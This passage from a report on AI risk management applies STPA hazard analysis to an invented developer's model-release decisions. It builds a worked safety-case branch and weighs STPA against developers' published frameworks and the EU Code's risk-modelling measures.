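The analysis specifies what a controller needs to know from evaluations and when. Controllers use the results to update their process models. A framework might list the tests for dangerous chemistry without specifying that the results must apply to the version being considered for release and arrive before the decision.

Analysts can also use unsafe control actions to identify where a developer needs an emergency procedure. For example, the risk of withdrawing a version too late (UCA-6) is a reason to set a deadline and decide in advance who gives the order. The procedure also contains control actions, so the analyst has to ask the same four questions about it. Returning to an earlier version can be unsafe (UCA-5), so the procedure should name a replacement version that staff have tested with the current filters, or allow the service to stop.

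Mylius adds that companies could share loss scenarios with governments, which could use them to plan and rehearse their response to an incident. During a real incident, a control structure could help people from different organisations see who can do what. He has not tried any of these uses in a company, and recommends that researchers study each one with worked examples.

### A safety case from one branch

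Mylius also gives an eight-step pattern for turning an STPA into a safety case. The pattern uses the Claims, Arguments, Evidence format, in which arguments break a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support them. The table applies the pattern to one branch of the invented developer's analysis.

| Step | Mylius's pattern | The developer's branch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim that the system is safe to deploy in a certain context | The model is safe for the public to use |
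| 2 | Break this claim down into the losses that stakeholders will not accept | L-1 is the only loss on the list |
| 3 | Claim that each loss is prevented | People do not die or suffer injuries with the model's help |
| 4 | Argue that preventing certain hazards prevents the loss | The developer must prevent H-1 and H-2; this branch follows H-1 |
| 5 | Argue that specific control actions prevent each hazard | The release board approves only versions that stay within their safeguards |
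| 6 | Identify how each control action could be unsafe | UCA-2: the board approves a version that exceeds its safeguards |
| 7 | Set out the loss scenarios behind each unsafe control action | Scenario 1: the board relies on a result for an earlier version |
| 8 | Give evidence that mitigations are in place or that the system meets its safety requirements | Records show a finished evaluation of the same version, with a score below 50, before each of the last 26 approvals (illustrative) |

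The records at the bottom of the branch are evidence that the board no longer relies on old results, which removes one cause of UCA-2. A single override of R-1 would weaken the evidence at step 8, and a reader could follow the branch upward to see which claims that affects.

The top claim is too broad. L-1 covers only deaths and injuries, so the developer has shown nothing about privacy or fraud and should narrow the claim. The word "prevented" is also too strong, because the fault tree still gave a 0.008 chance per release that a version would exceed its safeguards, even with no overrides of R-1. The developer can claim only that the remaining risk is acceptable, and needs an estimate of that risk and a limit to support the claim. Jackson and colleagues likewise recommend using the results of risk models as evidence in a safety case.

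Step 7 can also leave a gap because, taken literally, it includes only scenarios that lead to an unsafe control action. It would miss a case where the board correctly refuses a version but the release software publishes it anyway, because no unsafe control action has occurred. Thomas's four classes of scenario include this case, so the developer can avoid the gap by listing all four.

Mylius writes that the pattern can build confidence that a safety case has not missed any causes of a loss. That confidence extends only to causes the analysts could identify from their control structure. If the structure omits the chief executive who sets the release calendar, the safety case will be incomplete even if every branch has good evidence.

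### What developers' frameworks describe

Mylius examined the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI that were current in early 2025. They mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasts, but none described a systematic method for identifying hazards. These versions date from 2024 and 2025, so the finding does not show what the companies' 2026 frameworks contain. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues still described such frameworks as relying largely on qualitative or capability-based thresholds, such as "meaningful uplift" for someone trying to make a biological weapon.

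Mylius recommends that developers name their hazard analysis method in their frameworks so that outsiders can judge their claims about risk. Under the Code, a signatory's framework must describe at a high level how the company assesses systemic risk, and the AI Office receives the framework unredacted. The company must also report the results of its risk modelling for each model. But it has to publish summaries only if and insofar as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public may not learn which method it used. Companies must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months and could name their method then.

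### Choosing STPA as the risk-modelling method

The best reason for a developer to choose STPA is that the analysis can begin before the developer knows how its system will fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and limit most failures in advance, while general-purpose AI works in open-ended settings. For STPA, the analyst needs to know who controls what, which a company can find out by asking its staff. STPA also covers delays, conflicting responsibilities and missing reports, which tests of the model cannot reveal.

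STPA also leads to rules that a company either keeps or breaks. Touzet and colleagues studied five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates. They argue that firm guarantees are hard to give for AI because nobody fully understands how the models work. R-1 avoids part of this difficulty because it concerns the company's decisions, which people can check. However, it guarantees only that the board had an evaluation result for the right version of the model, which could still do something the evaluation missed.

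STPA's lack of probabilities is not the only argument against using it alone. Touzet and colleagues define a risk scenario as a chain that continues until somebody suffers harm. The invented developer's analysis ends earlier, when a dangerous version enters public use or a dangerous user has access. It does not examine how an attacker would get the ingredients, avoid the police or reach the victims, so it cannot show which of these steps the AI model makes easier. An analyst could draw a wider boundary, but the company does not control attackers, and a model of attacks describes their choices more directly.

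STPA also does not determine whether a company should release a model. The Code allows companies to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. Barrett and colleagues applied STPA to loss of control, one of the Code's four risks, but did not address how much risk is acceptable. A developer can use their framework to identify ways control could be lost, but must decide that by other means.

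Mylius responds to the objection that STPA is subjective by arguing that numerical estimates can fail for unprecedented events, and that expert judgement may then be the best available guide. This is a fair defence of using STPA to find scenarios, but the Code still requires an estimate of their probability and severity, even if it is qualitative. Jackson and colleagues also report that experts struggle to give informed estimates without earlier data.

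A developer can therefore make a reasonable case for STPA under Measure 3.3 for the parts of the pathway it controls. It would also need a model of attackers for the rest of the pathway and an estimation method for Measure 3.4. A company that already has good attack models but no systematic account of its own decisions would gain more from adding STPA than one in the opposite position.

The AI Office would also have to compare the results, which Jackson and colleagues warn becomes difficult when several groups use different kinds of model for the same risk. Even two companies that both use STPA could draw boundaries and divide control actions differently. Mylius suggests that developers work with an independent organisation such as the Frontier Model Forum on common terms, boundaries and control actions. He would wait to standardise the method strictly until analysts have applied it to more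 threats, because they don't yet know which details need to be the same.
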